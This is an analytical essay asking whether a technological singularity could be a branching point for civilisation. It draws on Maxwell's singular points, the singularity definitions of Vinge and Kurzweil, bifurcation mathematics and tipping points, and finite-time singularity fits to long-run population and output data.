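# Can a technological event be a branching point for a whole civilisation?

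## What would count as a branching point for a civilisation

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technical change, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot continue as before. Mathematicians, engineers and novelists have discussed the idea since the 1950s. Some of them also claim that the singularity would be a branching point for humanity, meaning a moment when more than one lasting future is possible and a small difference determines which one follows. One could make the same claim about farming, printing or nuclear weapons, and it would need the same kind of support.

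If the long-run future would be much the same whatever people did around the time of a technological event, care and restraint in those years would be worth about as much as in any others. But if the event is a branching point, a handful of decisions could matter more than centuries of effort before or afterwards. In a talk on the singularity, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (2005) quoted the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought it perhaps no exaggeration to call the here and now "the most crucial location in space and time" after the big bang. Rees had in mind the whole range of threats to humanity, most of which could happen without a singularity.

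### Maxwell's singular points

In *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, which he read in Cambridge on 11 February 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell asked whether the progress of physics lent any support to determinism. He called a system stable when an infinitely small change in its present state changes its later state only by an infinitely small amount, and unstable when such a change can make a finite difference within a finite time. Because nobody knows the present state exactly, nobody can reliably predict an unstable system, even if strict laws govern every step.

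Physicists rely on the rule that like causes have like effects. Maxwell argued that the rule holds in most places but fails in a few. In a certain kind of crystal, for example, slightly changing the direction of a ray of light inside usually changes its direction outside only slightly. But near two of the infinitely many possible directions, a small change inside makes a large change outside. Maxwell called such places singularities or singular points, and he expected more complicated things than crystals to have far more of them.

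Maxwell then applied the idea to people. He wrote that we sometimes find ourselves on "a physical or moral watershed", where a deviation too slight to notice determines which of two valleys we go down. Determinists and believers in free will could both accept this, since they disagreed only about what causes the deviation. Singular points are isolated and take up a negligible part of a life, so we can usually predict what a person of settled character will do. Yet Maxwell thought that every great result of human effort depends on using these points when they occur.

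Maxwell put forks and triggers in the same list, but they are different. A watershed is a fork, because a traveller who crosses it ends up in one of two valleys. A spark in a forest full of dry wood is a trigger, because it releases energy that was already stored. If sparks are common, stamping one out may delay the fire by a week, and the spark that does catch determines only when the fire starts. Claims about whole societies can mistake a trigger for a fork. Showing that one laboratory or one politician set something off does not show that things would have gone differently without them.

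In 1879 Maxwell described a cleaner fork in a letter to the scientist Francis Galton, drawing on French work on the equations of motion. A moving body can reach a phase at which two paths are both possible and the forces are the same for both. At this "bifurcation of path", as he called it, something other than the forces has to settle which way the body goes. (Mathematicians now use "bifurcation" for a change in the number or stability of a system's long-run states, which is another matter.)

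Maxwell wrote that every being above a certain rank has singular points, and "the higher the rank, the more of them". He compared human nature with lower organisms and did not put civilisations at the top of the ranking. He expected complex things to follow this pattern but did not claim to have proved it, and he counted people in crowds among the predictable cases. Two of his examples, the little word that starts a war and the spore that blights all the potatoes, involve whole societies, but he gave no argument for either.

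The ranking also makes it harder to argue that a single event could be decisive. If a civilisation had a great many singular points, a later one could undo what an earlier one had settled. A singularity that fixed the future for good would have to be the last of these points, or at least more consequential than any that came after it, and Maxwell's essay gives no reason to expect that.

### The other meaning of the word

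The "singularity" in "technological singularity" comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could no longer go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's summary, and it comes directly after von Neumann's worry that future people might lose interest in abstract science and turn to entirely different things. It describes acceleration and an ending, but no branching point.

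In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". He tied it to one cause, the creation of intelligence greater than human, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He argued that humans outpaced other animals by running "what if" experiments in their heads instead of waiting for natural selection, and that faster minds would outpace humans in the same way. In the 2005 talk, he explained why he had borrowed the term. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing need become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change, so what lies beyond is harder to know.

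A limit on prediction, though, is a fact about forecasters, who may be unable to foresee even a future with no branching points. Vinge's observer cannot describe what lies ahead at all, whereas Maxwell's traveller may be able to describe both valleys and still not know which one he will end up in.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word a third sense in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the singularity as a period when technical change is so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". For him it is the steep part of a smooth exponential curve. Growth rates stay finite, and mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture"; it looks like a break only to people whose own minds have not sped up. Most of the chapter describes one path, through six epochs of evolution to a universe full of intelligence. Kurzweil allows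 for another in a single sentence, where he acknowledges that the singularity will also amplify the power to act on destructive inclinations, so its full story is not yet written.

These meanings are hard to reconcile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the field into schools and noticed that their modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends the curve of computer power to 2099 and bases predictions on it cannot also hold that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, including accelerating change, the prediction horizon and a crisis of growing complexity, but none of them was a split between lasting futures.

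In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the think tank Sapience Project, Amnon Eden (2016) concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three ingredients: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* similarly describes a quantity whose accelerating growth produces a discontinuity in human history. The three ingredients need not occur together. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the next step need be no more important than earlier ones.

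Acceleration is growth at a rising rate in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output. It does not by itself imply a branch. Kurzweil illustrates it with lily pads that keep doubling on a lake. They cover less than one per cent of the water when the owner leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The growth curve has no fork. The owner could have saved the fish by staying at home, but that alternative comes from the owner and can't be found by studying the growth rate.

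Discontinuity comes closer, since Eden explains it as a turning point in human history that might take a few hours or several decades. But a turning point is found by comparing history before and after an event, while finding a branching point requires comparing what followed the event with what could have followed instead. A historian with perfect records could make the first comparison without knowing how to make the second.

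Superintelligence is a level of ability so far above ours that IQ scores lose their meaning. Knowing how capable a mind is isn't enough to predict what it will do, or whether several such minds, built by different people, would arrange the world in the same way. Sandberg asks a similar question about transitions in which smaller units merge under a higher level of control, as single cells did when they formed bodies. He asks whether these transitions are "convergent or divergent", that is, whether similar circumstances would produce similar or different forms of organisation. He calls this a key issue worth exploring but doesn't answer it.

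Even together, the three ingredients produce a branch only with a further premise, for instance that the conduct of the new minds would depend on some detail of how people built them. Some writers on advanced AI argue for such a premise, and their arguments have to be assessed separately. It is also easy to mistake an ambiguous term for a branching point. Eden points out that "singularity" can refer to dangerous machine intelligence or to humans who enhance themselves and escape disease and old age. He treats these as two separate hypotheses that share a name, although they look like a bad future and a good one leading out of the same event.

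### Four tests

A claim that an event is a branching point for a civilisation has to pass four tests. The table lists them and applies them to a river going over a waterfall and a ball resting on a ridge between two valleys.

| Test | What has to be true | River at a waterfall | Ball on a ridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternatives | Several outcomes were open | No: all the water lands in one pool | Yes: there are two valleys |
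| Sensitivity | A small cause could decide | No: a stone in the stream changes nothing downstream | Yes: a breath of wind is enough |
| Persistence | The result lasts | Yes: the water does not climb back | Yes, if the valleys are deep |
| Scope | It holds for the whole species (here, for the whole river or every ball) | Yes: every drop goes over | Yes for one ball; doubtful for a thousand |

The waterfall is a threshold, a level past which a system changes markedly whether or not more than one outcome was open. It is loud, sudden and final, and it matters greatly to anyone floating towards it, but it fails both tests for a branch. The ball on the ridge may roll off without anyone noticing. How dramatic an event appears is therefore poor evidence of whether it is a branching point, which matters because singularity writers mostly describe drama.

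The right response also differs. It makes sense to prepare for a threshold with a single outcome, but at a branch a civilisation may be able to steer. Whether alternatives exist depends on which system is being considered. A canoeist on the same river can paddle to the bank, though the water can't change its course. When somebody calls a technology unstoppable, it therefore helps to find out whether they mean the overall process or the choices open to people within it.

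Alternatives and sensitivity to small causes need separate evidence. If a small cause could decide the outcome, more than one outcome must have been possible. But several outcomes can be possible even when only a large cause could change which one occurs, just as a ball at the bottom of a valley may need an enormous shove to reach the next valley. Two societies that started out alike and ended up very different would be good evidence that history had alternatives, but not that a small cause made the difference.

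An event is a branching point for a civilisation only if the difference between its possible outcomes lasts. An event can have permanent effects without meeting this condition. If a society misses an invention and makes it thirty years later, many people may die because of the delay, but the society's long-run future may be much the same as it would have been.

The everyday picture of a ball on a ridge hides the test of scope, because a ball is a single object and a species is billions of people in a great many societies. If a thousand balls are set along the ridge, they will probably scatter into both valleys. Each ball will have had its own branching point, but the group as a whole will only have spread out. For all of them to roll into the same valley together, something has to tie them to one another. A country can therefore pass through a real branching point without humanity passing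 through one.

### Fast, irreversible, open

People often treat three claims about the singularity as one: that change will be fast, that it will be irreversible, and that it could go several ways. Only the third is about branching, though irreversibility bears on the persistence test. Speed and irreversibility can also occur separately. A river returns to its bed within days of a flash flood, while the sea can take centuries to wear away a cliff permanently.

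Public statements in 2026 show how much the differences matter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that humanity was now in the singularity and that it would be "hugely positive" for the world, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. In *Import AI 477*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a lecture he had given at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October. He agreed that the early stages had begun, but said that humanity's share in the benefits depended on "proper foresight and restraint". This condition implies that more than one outcome is possible, whereas Altman's remark does not. It is a separate question whether anything small could decide between those outcomes.

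Others accept one of the claims but not another. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the technology executive Robert Szczerba, who grants that AI is "advancing unusually fast" but denies that this means "we've passed a point of no return". In the same article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever but notices nothing at the time. The comparison implies an irreversible change without a visible jolt. It also allows only one outcome, so it illustrates a branching point no better than the waterfall does.

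Vinge's 1993 essay is the clearest example of a threshold claim being conflated with a branching claim. He argued for a threshold when he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. A few paragraphs later he described a branch, writing that "even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things" and that people are free to set the initial conditions so that events go in ways less hostile to them. The two claims are compatible, since an event can be certain to happen while its course remains open. But the argument from competition supports only the first claim, and the small trigger doesn't establish the second. Like Maxwell's spark, it may determine when the avalanche starts without affecting its path.

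The speed of a transition indirectly affects how much choice people have. In the 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years, from a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than a hundred hours. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff, partly because people with technologically amplified intelligence might keep up with events and exert some control. He compared a hard takeoff to an earthquake, quite possibly beyond any rational planning, and could imagine it starting as the side effect of an innocent experiment. Such an event might pass all four tests without anyone deciding anything. The case for treating the years around a singularity as uniquely important therefore requires a branching point, but also someone who can influence the outcome and knows which way to push it. Vinge acknowledged in 1993 that, as with starting avalanches, it may not be clear what the right nudge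 is.

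## What the mathematics of bifurcation requires

Writers who announce that humanity has reached a bifurcation borrow the word in its modern mathematical sense, a change in the number or stability of a system's long-run states. One short equation contains most of what they borrow:

dx/dt = rx − x³ + h

Here x is the state of the system and dx/dt is the speed at which it changes. The letters r and h stand for conditions that stay fixed or change slowly. The sign of r determines whether small departures from zero shrink or grow, and h is a steady push in one direction. *Bifurcations*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California San Diego, derives the equation from a crude model of a magnet, in which x is the magnetisation of a piece of metal, h is the magnetic field around it, and r rises as the metal cools.

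### Forks and folds

With no push (h = 0), the system can rest only where dx/dt = rx − x³ = 0. If r is negative, the only solution is x = 0, and it is stable because a disturbance in either direction dies away. If r is positive, there are three solutions, at 0, +√r and −√r. Zero is now unstable, because any slight departure from it grows, and the other two are stable. When r = 1, the stable solutions are +1 and −1.

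This line of algebra describes Maxwell's watershed. As r rises above zero, the resting place becomes a ridge with a valley on each side, and a disturbance too small to measure can determine which valley the system ends up in. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of its graph.

If r stays at 1 and the system starts at −1, slowly increasing h moves the lower stable state and the ridge towards each other. At h = 0.2 they are at about −0.88 and −0.21. They meet at about −0.58 when h reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, and neither exists above that value. The system then moves to the only remaining stable state, near +1.15. By symmetry, the upper state vanishes when h falls below −0.385. *Cusp bifurcation* (Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov, 2007) describes the combinations of r and h that allow two stable states as a wedge, outside which there is only one.

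Reducing h to 0.38 again doesn't bring the system back, because the upper state it now occupies survives until h falls to −0.385. This is called hysteresis, which means that the push needed to reverse a change differs from the push that caused it. At h = 0 the system may be at +1 or at −1, depending only on its history. Hysteresis gives the persistence test a more exact meaning than "for ever", because it specifies how large a push would reverse the change. It requires a positive r, since x retraces its path as h rises and falls when r is negative.

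The disappearance of a stable state is a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Unlike a pitchfork bifurcation, it isn't a branching point, because a system that loses its only nearby stable state can go only one way. Small causes can still matter if the push, h, is going to peak close to the critical value, since the system stays where it was if h peaks at 0.38 but not if it peaks at 0.39. But if h will keep rising whatever anyone does, the last small increase determines only when the system leaves that state.

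### How a small cause decides

A true pitchfork needs a balance between its two sides that few real systems have. Nené, Rivington and Zaikin (2018), in *Sensitivity of asymmetric rate-dependent critical systems to initial conditions*, use the same equation to study how a cell settles on one type or another, and examine how a constant push, h, changes the fork. With h = 0.05, the fork splits into two disconnected parts. As r rises, the system moves smoothly along the favoured side. The alternative appears only when r reaches about 0.26, at a distance of 0.88 from the system's current state. Without random disturbances, every run that starts from the original resting state ends on the favoured side.

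Random disturbances, or noise, reopen the matter. If there is no push at all, each branch has a probability close to one half wherever the system started, as *Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise* proves. With a push, Nené and colleagues give an approximate formula for the share of runs that end on the favoured branch:

½ [1 + erf((h/σ)(π/γ)^¼)]

In this formula σ is the strength of the noise, γ is the speed at which r rises, and erf is a standard function that climbs from 0 towards 1. Take h = 0.05 and σ = 0.1. When γ = 1, about 83 per cent of runs end on the favoured side. The share rises to more than 99 per cent when γ = 0.01 and falls to about 62 per cent when γ = 100. The slower the passage, the more reliably a weak but steady influence decides the outcome. Nicolis and Prigogine (1981), in *Symmetry breaking and pattern selection in far-from-equilibrium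 systems*, had already described how a weak outside field can bias the pattern that a chemical system forms.

Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff because people might keep some control over it. If the transition were a fork of this type, a slow passage would favour steady influences over accidents, but this would apply to unwanted influences as well.

The moment of branching is also less sharp than a fork suggests, because a system can stay near its old resting place for some time after that place has become unstable. According to *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, this delay is long if the noise is extremely weak and short if it is moderate, while strong noise blurs the whole diagram. The new valleys are also shallow at first. In the equation without a push, each has a depth of r²/4, so at r = 0.1 it is a hundredth as deep as at r = 1. An early outcome is therefore easy to undo, and it becomes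 lasting only because r keeps rising.

### Three ways to tip

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) divides sudden shifts into three types by cause and produces all three in one simple climate model. In the model, ocean temperature depends on incoming sunlight and on the ice that reflects some of it.

One cause is slow change in a condition. The sunlight weakens by 0.04 per cent of its original strength each year until the warm state disappears. This is a fold, so once the sunlight has passed the critical value only one outcome remains. (Slow change can also lead through a pitchfork, and then two outcomes are open.)

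A random shock can also cause the change. The sunlight stays constant, but fluctuations carry the temperature over the ridge and the planet freezes. More than one outcome is possible here, because the warm state still exists and the shock might not have come. The size of the shock needed depends on the slow conditions. In the equation with r = 1, the ridge is 0.25 above the floor of the lower valley when h = 0, but only 0.025 above it when h = 0.3, so a disturbance that was harmless before can now be enough. Someone who studies only the final shock will therefore overestimate its importance. If shocks keep coming for long enough, one of them will almost certainly carry the system over the ridge, so each shock affects little more than the timing.

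The remaining cause is change that is too fast. The stable state still exists, but it moves faster than the system can follow. Suppose a system closes a tenth of the gap to its stable state each year, while that state moves by two units a year. The system will end up trailing by about twenty units. If the edge of the valley is only fifteen units from the stable state, the system falls out. In the climate model, Ashwin and colleagues shifted the relation between temperature and ice from one setting to another at different speeds. At a rate of 0.18 per year, the temperature moved away from its stable state and then returned. At 0.19 it never returned. Both runs had the same starting and final settings, so the outcomes differed because the first rate was below the critical value of about 0.185 and the second was above it.

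This shows how accelerating technology could produce a branch. If laws and institutions adapt at a limited speed, and if a society has another lasting condition to fall into, the pace of invention could determine which condition it ends up in. Both are additional assumptions. The second doesn't follow from rate-induced tipping, because Ashwin and colleagues also found such tipping in a system with only one stable state.

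Faster change is sometimes safer. Ashwin and colleagues sketch cases in which a slow change causes tipping and a sufficiently fast one avoids it. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) describes systems with several critical rates and raises the question of whether most tipping in nature is caused by the speed of change rather than by crossing a critical level.

### Slowing down as a warning

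The equation also yields a warning sign, because recovery from small disturbances slows as a bifurcation approaches. With h = 0 and r = −1, a small disturbance loses about two thirds of its size in one unit of time. With r = −0.01, the same loss takes a hundred units. Teaching notes in Shocklab's *Pitchfork Bifurcations* plot this effect, called critical slowing down. It also appears before a fold. With r = 1, the rate of recovery around the lower state is 2 when h = 0, about 0.86 when h = 0.3, and 0.19 when h = 0.38. Because each disturbance lingers, successive measurements resemble one another more and stray further from the average. An observer can look for both changes without knowing the equation, and archaeologists have looked for them in the remains of past societies.

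However, the sign may not appear, because a random shock or an excessive rate of change can tip a system whose stability has not weakened. Ashwin and colleagues add that the method relies on conditions drifting much more slowly than the system recovers, and that there is no general reason to expect this. The assumption would be especially poor for a singularity, which is supposed to be fast. Even when the sign does appear, it doesn't show which side of a fork the system will take, or whether a fork or a fold lies ahead, since recovery slows before both.

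### From chemistry to civilisations

The sociologist Grossetti (2003), in *Eléments de discussion pour une sociologie des bifurcations*, found two metaphors behind the use of "bifurcation" in the social sciences. One is a road junction, where the branches already exist and someone takes one, as a pupil does when choosing a type of school. The other is a change of state in a dynamical system, which may produce an arrangement that nobody had listed. Grossetti objects that social scientists have stretched the second metaphor to cover any radical change with small causes, when that kind of sensitivity properly belongs to chaotic systems. The objection is fair for folds but a little too strict for pitchforks, where small causes do matter.

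Much of the use of "bifurcation" beyond its mathematical meaning goes back to Ilya Prigogine, a chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1977 for work on systems that keep their structure by taking in energy. In *Fluctuations and order in ecosystem dynamics*, an ecologist recalls the idea that Prigogine and Nicolis called order through fluctuations, in which arbitrary microscopic events determine which course a system follows at a bifurcation. UIA's *Encyclopedia of World Problems* quotes Prigogine's remark that a system at a bifurcation has to "choose" between alternatives, and in the next sentence moves on to the situation of the whole world.

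In *The Networked Society*, an essay for a collection honouring the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, Prigogine (2000) also counted farming, fossil fuels and information technology as social bifurcations. He linked farming to a larger flow of energy. Energy use can at least be estimated, but it would serve as r, the changing condition. He described the result as a complex and hierarchical society, which is not yet a quantity that could serve as x.

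Wallerstein applied the idea to what he called the modern world-system, the capitalist economy that links many states. According to CLACSO's *A complex system long of equilibrium*, he argued that the system's cycles never quite return to their starting point, so they add up to long-run trends. Eventually the fluctuations become too wide and erratic for its institutions to survive. The system then bifurcates, and after a chaotic transition one or more other systems replace it. In a 1997 interview that Grossetti quotes, Wallerstein called this last phase a moment of real choice, when every small action can have a large effect.

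In this version, the trends and the size of the swings around them can be plotted. Widening swings are also roughly what critical slowing down would produce. But testing the account would require choosing in advance which series to use and how wide the swings must be to count as too wide. The claim about small actions needs separate support, since swings also widen before a fold.

The systems theorist Ervin Laszlo, in *Challenges of Society at the Dawn of the 21st Century*, argued that Prigogine's dynamics apply to society because it is an open system far from thermodynamic equilibrium, and that globalisation follows the course of a bifurcation. But a system can meet both conditions without bifurcating, as a candle flame does when it burns steadily until the wax runs out. Researchers would also need a way to measure globalisation before they could look for its stable states. Laszlo adds that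 society consists of conscious agents, which makes the comparison with chemistry harder.

Georgiy Malinetskiy (2025), of the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, gives the standard definition of bifurcation in *Humankind and the World at the Point of Bifurcation*. He illustrates it with Euler's column, a vertical rod that stays straight under a light load but bends left or right under a heavier one, depending on tiny imperfections. He then argues that humanity is at such a point today. He sees four paths from it: a digital empire of total control, a religious new Middle Ages, a technological breakthrough of the type he associates with Elon Musk, and the scientific humanism of the Soviet philosopher Ivan Frolov, which he prefers. He therefore treats technology as one of the branches rather than the cause of the branching. He expects relations between people to decide the future,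 and thinks that the age of headlong technical progress is over.

Malinetskiy presents two measured series, US productivity growth and world population. Productivity growth exceeded 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and later fell. For most of history, population followed a curve that would have reached infinity around 2025 (a finite-time singularity), but its growth then slowed sharply. He calls this the steepest turn in human history. That may be so, but it would not by itself make the slowdown a branching point, and he fits no equation with two stable states to either series. He also says that the slowdown is happening at different speeds in different countries, which looks more like a single outcome reached at different times than a split between outcomes. He takes the four paths from books by Attali, Berdyaev, Frolov and others, not from the data.

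### What the transfer lacks

There is a serious mathematical argument for expecting the same few patterns everywhere. Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov explain that a system with any number of variables can, near a bifurcation of this type, reduce to the one-variable equation. Malinetskiy similarly contrasts the many systems with the few bifurcations. If that is right, nobody needs a full theory of society. But the theorem applies only if the system follows a fixed and smooth rule, has a resting state, and loses the pull back towards that state in exactly one direction. It describes what happens close to such a point, but gives no reason to think that a civilisation has one.

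The variable x could be population, energy use, political freedom or the number of independent states, and whether there is a bifurcation may depend on the choice. Population, for example, might have one stable level while political freedom has two. The same change can also be abrupt in one measure and gradual in another. Unless they agree on a variable, two people who disagree about whether humanity is at a bifurcation may just be talking about different variables.

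The rules by which a society changes also change over time. A magnet obeys the same equation before and after it cools, but a society that invents money or the limited company then changes in new ways. A modeller can try treating the rules as further variables, but each new variable needs data, and there is only one human history to draw on. Physicists, by contrast, can cool a magnet a thousand times and count how often it ends up pointing each way.

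People react to forecasts too. A warning of a food shortage may lead to hoarding, which causes the shortage, or to rationing, which prevents it. Publishing an estimate of h therefore changes h. Modellers can include such reactions as another feedback, but then they have to know how people will respond to the model.

A historian raised similar doubts on a mailing list for world-systems researchers. In *Re: Prigogine & Co.*, wwagar (2003) agreed that Prigogine's work lends itself to world-systems analysis, but pointed out that Hegel's metaphysics had lent itself just as well to Marx, although countless other Hegelians read Hegel quite differently. When a theory fits a view of history this easily, the fit gives little support to that view.

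### What a rough model can still do

The vocabulary may still be useful without an equation. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of tipping points in climate science, ecology and social research, and defends a looser form of the concept that requires three properties. A feedback must reinforce itself, so that each unit of change produces at least one more, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and begins to squeal. A small extra change in conditions must be able to trigger a large response. And the new state must persist when conditions return to what they were.

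These requirements exclude some cases, which is a good sign. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the spread of smartphones doesn't qualify because it had feedback and lock-in but no sharp threshold. They answer the objection that nobody can find the critical number by explaining that there is usually no single number, because several conditions combine. The Amazon rainforest, for example, might survive losing half its trees in one climate but collapse after losing a fifth of them in another. They accept that thresholds are weakest in social systems, where people can see them coming and shift them, but argue that decision-makers act on imprecise knowledge all the time.

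This is a good reply when someone can identify the feedback. For electric cars, more drivers mean more charging points, which attract more drivers, and a government can strengthen or weaken that loop without knowing any value of h. The loop for a whole civilisation is harder to identify. The three properties also don't include a choice between outcomes, so a waterfall could have all of them. Self-reinforcing growth leads to a fork only if it can run in more than one direction, as x can in the equation.

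A rough model can also support the claim that a system has branching points without showing how close the system is to one. Observable feedbacks may make it reasonable to think that societies sometimes face such points. Malinetskiy's claim that the choice is taking place today would need evidence that the old state is giving way, such as at least one measured quantity that has begun to recover more slowly from disturbances.

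## What long-run records of population and output show

Population and economic output are among the few measures of human activity that researchers have tried to estimate over ten thousand years or more. For most of that time, both grew faster as they grew larger. Several researchers have fitted curves to these estimates that reach infinity on a specific date, usually in this century. Some readers have interpreted that date as the arrival of the singularity, and a few of them have also interpreted it as a branching point. The curves come from one short equation, so anyone can check whether it contains a branching point.

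### How a growth curve reaches infinity

Let y stand for population or output. Under exponential growth, y rises by the same percentage every year. Suppose instead that the percentage itself rises with y:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The growth rate (dy/dt divided by y) equals s·y^B, where s is a positive constant. If B is 0, growth is again exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles.

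Now divide both sides by y^(1+B) and add up the changes from time 0, when y has the value y₀, to a later time t. The result is

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

If B is above 0, the right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(sB·y₀^B). Since y^(−B) equals 1/y^B, it can reach zero only if y becomes infinite. This value of t is the finite-time singularity, and it depends only on s, B and the starting level y₀.

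With B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. An exponential curve never reaches infinity in a finite time, because its doublings all take equally long.

The equation has one solution for each starting level, so it contains no alternatives. With B = 1, if a population 1,000 years from the date loses one per cent of its members, the date comes ten years later. Shortly before the original date, that population would be far smaller than one that had no such loss, but it would be following the same curve ten years behind, so the difference in size is not the sensitivity that a branching point needs.

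A growth equation can contain a branching point if it includes losses. If a fixed share d of y disappears each year, because people die and tools wear out, the equation becomes dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) − d·y. Gains and losses balance at y = (d/s)^(1/B), but the balance is unstable. Above that level y grows faster and faster, and below it y shrinks towards zero.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the economist Roodman (2020) simulated a growth model with population, capital, skills and technology. Two runs began with the same population, but the first had about a third of one per cent more of everything else (0.03117 units compared with 0.03107). The first run stagnated for a long time and then grew explosively, while the second never escaped from poverty.

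This growth model has a branching point that passes the tests of alternatives and sensitivity. It comes at the beginning, when the economy is tiny, long before the curve turns steep.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known date comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper by three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. *Doomsday* proposed that a population of creatures that can communicate grows faster as it gets larger, whereas biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth because members compete for food. It argued that such creatures form coalitions until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and that a larger coalition plays better.

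Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve of the type derived above, with B very close to 1. The curve reached infinity at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the figures available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

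A simplified version appears in a recent paper by three physicists, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*. With population N in millions, it is

N = 215,000/(2026 − t)

For 1960 this formula gives 3.3 billion people, when the actual number was about 3 billion. For 2025 it gives 215 billion, about 26 times the actual number of a little over 8 billion. The original formula, with its slightly later date, does a little better, giving 2.8 billion for 1960 and 96 billion for 2025.

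Growth had stopped following the pattern long before 2025. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The social scientist Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, dates the departure from the curve to the early 1970s. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports, however, that population was still above the predicted level in 1994. The two accounts disagree mostly because they use different curves. The original formula gives 5.6 billion for 1994, while the version Korotayev plots gives 6.5 billion.

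The fit broke down because families became smaller. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in 2015–20. One explanation, which Roodman builds into his model, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Inventions increasingly made people richer, whereas before they had mostly allowed more people to live.

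Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to bring the average family down to just above two children, and they suggested heavy taxes on larger families as one option. Fertility has since come quite close to that target without any worldwide mechanism, which shows that the curve left out something important about how people behave.

### Why growth might speed up with size

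In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the accelerating curve a firmer theoretical basis and tested the theory on population estimates going back a million years. In Roodman's summary of the argument, many people can use one idea at once, so if everyone has some chance of having a useful idea, a larger population makes faster technical progress. Better technology then feeds more people, and for most of history population rose until income fell back to subsistence. The population's growth rate therefore rises with its size. Using figures up to 1960, Kremer estimated B at 1.22.

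Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy extends the reasoning to economic output with a small example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, because there are twice as many workers and factories. Doubling technology doubles it again. If every input gains one unit over a generation, output rises from 1 to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises from 4 to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, and would grow 49-fold in the third. If technology had stood still, output would only have doubled each time.

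Most textbook models avoid this result. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, technology improves at a rate set from outside the model, so growth settles to a constant percentage. Roodman objects that growth is constant only because the modeller assumed it. The best evidence for constant growth is that output per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Roodman accepts that this is hard to reconcile with acceleration, but argues that nobody has a simple theory of the steadiness either. US population growth, the natural candidate for a steady driver, fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s.

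In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson described output over the past two million years as a sum of exponential terms, corresponding to toolmaking, farming and industry, rather than as one accelerating curve. Each term grows at a constant rate, but the faster ones start out much smaller and take a long time to become noticeable. If one activity doubles every 1,000 years, and another starts at a millionth of its size but doubles every 100 years, the second will overtake the first after about 2,200 years. From then on, the whole economy will seem to have switched to a faster growth rate.

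Hanson estimated from the pattern of past changes that the next mode of growth might double output within days. Such a change would deserve to be called a singularity, but it would still be a threshold with only one outcome. The starting sizes and growth rates of the terms in the equation determine in advance which term takes over and when, and the equation does not include decisions or accidents.

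### Histories with accidents in them

Roodman's model of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, allows for accidents. Its data run from 10,000 BCE, when output was $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. Random shocks occur continually in the model, and their effects persist because growth depends on the size of the economy. An epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, which would also delay everything the wheel made possible.

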